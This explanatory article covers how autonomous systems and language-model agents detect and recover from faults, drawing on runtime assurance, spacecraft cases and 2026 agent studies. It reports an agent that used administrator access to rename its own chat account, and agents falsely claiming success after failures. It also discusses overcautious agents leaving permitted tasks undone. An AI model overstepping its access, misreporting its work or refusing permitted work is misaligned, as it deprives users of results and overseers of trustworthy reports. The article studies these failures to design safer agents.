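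SLIM's fault was in an engine rather than a belief. When the engine failed, the software had a good estimate of the lander's position because it had correctly matched camera pictures to a map 14 times during the descent. One set of matches had corrected the altitude by about 1 km. Schiaparelli, by contrast, crashed with working engines but a false altitude estimate.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

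A neural network that controls a robot can fail in ways nobody predicted. Engineers can use runtime assurance, which pairs the network with a simple controller whose behaviour they have verified and adds a monitor that switches control between them.

Suppose a network steers a warehouse robot and the simple controller only brakes. The network may stay in charge as long as

d > v · t + v² / (2b) + e

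Suppose a robot's brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, and it could reach at most 2 m/s in that time. It could travel 1 metre before the brakes act and another 2 metres while slowing at 1 m/s². If the measured distance to the nearest obstacle could be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the robot has to start braking when that measurement is 3.3 metres. The monitor must take control from the network while braking can still succeed, even if the network's next command is the worst possible one. The network should get control back only at a larger distance, such as 5 metres, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

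Engineers do not have to verify the network, but what they prove about the other parts holds only if their assumptions are true. If the distance comes from a camera system that fails to detect glass doors, the robot will brake too late when it approaches one. The monitor therefore needs a distance measurement that does not depend on the network.

The fallback must also be safe in the situation where the robot uses it. Braking is safe for a slow warehouse robot, but a drone that switches off its motors will fall, and a car should not stop on a railway crossing. The Cruise robotaxi's fallback, pulling over, was dangerous because the car had misclassified the collision.

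### Agents that keep the false belief

Language-model agents often have time to stop, but they can also run for a long time without correcting the belief that caused the trouble. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator access to the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and waited for Alex to answer. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with the task undone and the account still under the wrong name.

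The researchers then examined 95 failed runs from other collections, in which several agents worked together, mostly on question answering and programming. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run, but the failure usually came much later.

| What happened | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
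| An agent mentioned the evidence but carried on | 19 |
| An agent received the evidence but never mentioned it | 41 |
| Something flagged a problem | 29 |
| The agents responded in some way | 34 |
| A response fully removed the false belief or plan | 0 |

72% of the runs contained evidence against the error, and in 88% of those nobody acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of all runs. Four responses removed part of the error. The agents typically chose a new action but kept the belief behind the old one, so they soon got stuck again.

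Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have made the same error again. Restoring an agent's memory also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. In the Alex Turner case, the account would still have had the wrong name.

A language model, Claude, read and labelled all the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its labels agree with those of human readers. In runs where humans had already labelled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it 59% of the time. The sample also contains only failed runs, and a run in which a response removed the error would often have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore does not show that agents never recover, and in some of the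 95 runs they repaired a serious error before a different one caused the failure.

Claude also judged which safeguards could have addressed each error. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence ranked first, as it could have addressed errors in 74% of runs. Fixing the task's terms at the start ranked second at 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the environment could have helped in 43%. These percentages are estimates, because nobody reran the agents with the safeguards.

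### Correcting the record without hiding the mistake

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deleting a mistake from an agent's history, which is meant to stop the agent from building on it. They used 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value in a plan, such as a week of meals. At each point, a new agent using GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over. The researchers edited the history it received but left the wrong value in the plan, and measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrong entries ended up correct.

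| History the new agent received | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the first agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |

The rewritten history contained the right value, but it also implied that the entry was finished. The new agents did worse with it than when the mistake was left visible. The truthful note helped mostly at the entry it named. In a separate test, a note that pointed out the error without giving the right value had no clear effect. This limits the method, because a real system may detect an error without knowing the right value.

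In a second experiment, an agent changed a database in a set of simulated everyday apps. The researchers then kept or undid the change, and told the next agent that the change had either succeeded or failed. The table shows how often the next agent completed the whole task.

| What the agent was told | Change present | Change absent |
|---|---|---|
| The change succeeded | 49% | 28% |
| The change failed | 38% | 45% |

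A false report lowered success in both cases and could also cause duplicate actions. On tasks where the change was a new database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message's explicit statement that no data had changed may explain part of this effect. Six of the eight models tested showed a clear difference between true and false reports.

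These mismatches also arise when researchers don't introduce them. In the meal-planning environment, agents had declared 1,074 tasks finished before the experiment began. In 393 of them, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent had received confirmation of saving. The confirmation was true, but it didn't show that the saved value was right.

### Training agents to recover

Developers usually train agents on examples of success, which contain few faults to recover from. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) added tool failures to recorded tasks, used GPT-5 to write suitable recoveries, and trained models on more than 50,000 of these examples. When a tool fails, the agent looks up the most similar case in a list of about 55 failures and follows its advice, which may be to retry, change the request, use another tool or give up.

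With the open model Gemma 3 12B, the agent recovered from 90% of failures, compared with 24% without training and 33% after training only on successful examples. Recovery fell to 61% without the list of cases. Recovering also lengthened the average task from about two steps to three.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because most of the faults came with a visible error, and GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the training examples and graded the results. By GPT-5's count, the trained agent also falsely claimed success after 17% of failures. The 90% and 17% figures add up to more than 100%, so some failures must count as both recoveries and false claims.

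Other training methods have produced smaller gains. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. Both versions took over at the same 191 points, each just after a failed tool call. The trained version corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original. *ReTerm* (2026) returns an agent to the point where it failed and has a stronger model finish the task from there. The agent then trains on the best continuations, so it practises recovering from its own mistakes.

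A poor attempt at recovery can be worse than no attempt. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard rarely try to recover without help and do it badly when they try. Accurate recovery helped them complete more tasks, but weak recovery could derail a run.

Training can also teach an agent to continue when it should stop. *Bench2Robust* (2026) notes that PALADIN does not control whether a task can still succeed after the fault. If most training examples end in success, the agent may learn to assume that it can always find a way forward. *Bench2Robust* therefore includes stopping among the responses an agent can learn to choose from, based on what its tools return.

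### A ladder of responses for language-model agents

Together, these results suggest five responses to a failed check, in order of increasing cost:

1. Observe again, if possible through a different tool or query.
2. Withdraw the belief and everything inferred from it.
3. Allow only actions that the agent can reverse.
4. Ask a person.
5. Stop.

Ordinary code should start this sequence and decide when to move to the next step, because agents often notice a problem and carry on anyway. No experiment has tested the whole sequence, so the steps may work less well together than their separate results suggest.

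The agent that was waiting for Alex Turner could have observed again by opening the chat to see who had received the message. A rule could have required this after five turns without progress.

Withdrawing a belief requires a record of what each belief rests on. The agent's notes might have looked like this:

- A: The message went to Alex. (Source: the agent's own summary)
- B: Alex will reply. (Based on A)
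- C: The next step is to wait. (Based on B)

Once the chat shows that someone else received the message, code can withdraw A, then B, then C, but it should keep any belief that has separate support. Computer scientists call this truth maintenance. If the agent replaced only C, with "send a reminder", it would write to the wrong person again, a pattern Wang and colleagues found in many runs.

The withdrawn belief should stay in the record, marked as false, with the reason and, if known, the correct value. Pakhomov and colleagues showed that a clean history can mislead an agent when the effects of the error remain. The record should therefore also list effects that need repair, such as the renamed account.

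Once a check fails, any irreversible action that depends on the suspect belief should wait. Code can enforce this by withholding permission to pay, delete or send messages while still letting the agent read and draft. The check must run before the action, since a few agents in AgentAbstain acted before they had seen the evidence. Some actions are only partly reversible. For example, an administrator can rename an account again but cannot undo what colleagues did while it had the wrong name.

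When the agent asks a person for help, it should state the belief in doubt, the evidence for and against it, and what it has already done. If it writes only "I can't continue", the person has to repeat the investigation.

If the agent has to stop, it should leave a list of completed and unfinished actions and remain able to receive instructions, as a spacecraft does in safe mode. The surrounding software must not supply an answer in the agent's place. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one system and found that a content filter had crashed the lead agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

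### The cost of stopping too often

False alarms add up over a long task. If an agent goes through 50 checks, and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent that stopped at every alarm would needlessly abandon almost two thirds of its tasks. If a second observation rules out nine out of ten false alarms, that figure falls to about 10%. The ladder therefore starts with the response that takes the least effort.

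Asking a person is worthwhile when

p · L > c

where p is the chance that the belief is wrong, L is the loss if the agent acts on it, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose a question costs €2 of an employee's time, and an agent has a 2% chance of being wrong about a €20 refund. The expected loss is €0.40, so the agent should go ahead. If a second observation also contradicts the belief and raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is €4 and the agent should ask. For a €2,000 refund, it should ask even at 2%.

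General instructions to be careful do not make this distinction. Under the strict policy that Liu and colleagues tested, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 left more tasks undone that it should have completed. People who are asked for approval too often may also start granting it without reading the requests. Because added responses can fail too, NASA warns engineers against getting caught up in "trying to protect the protection" and advises them to check that each response removes more risk than it adds.

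Stopping halfway can do harm too. Suppose an agent is changing a traveller's flight. It cancels the old booking, and then a check fails before the agent has made the new one, so the traveller has no flight. Spacecraft approaching a dock have hold points, where they can wait safely before the next move, and developers can design tasks with similar points. If the agent books a refundable new flight before it cancels the old one, it can stop between the two steps, and the traveller will have two flights until someone sorts out the problem.
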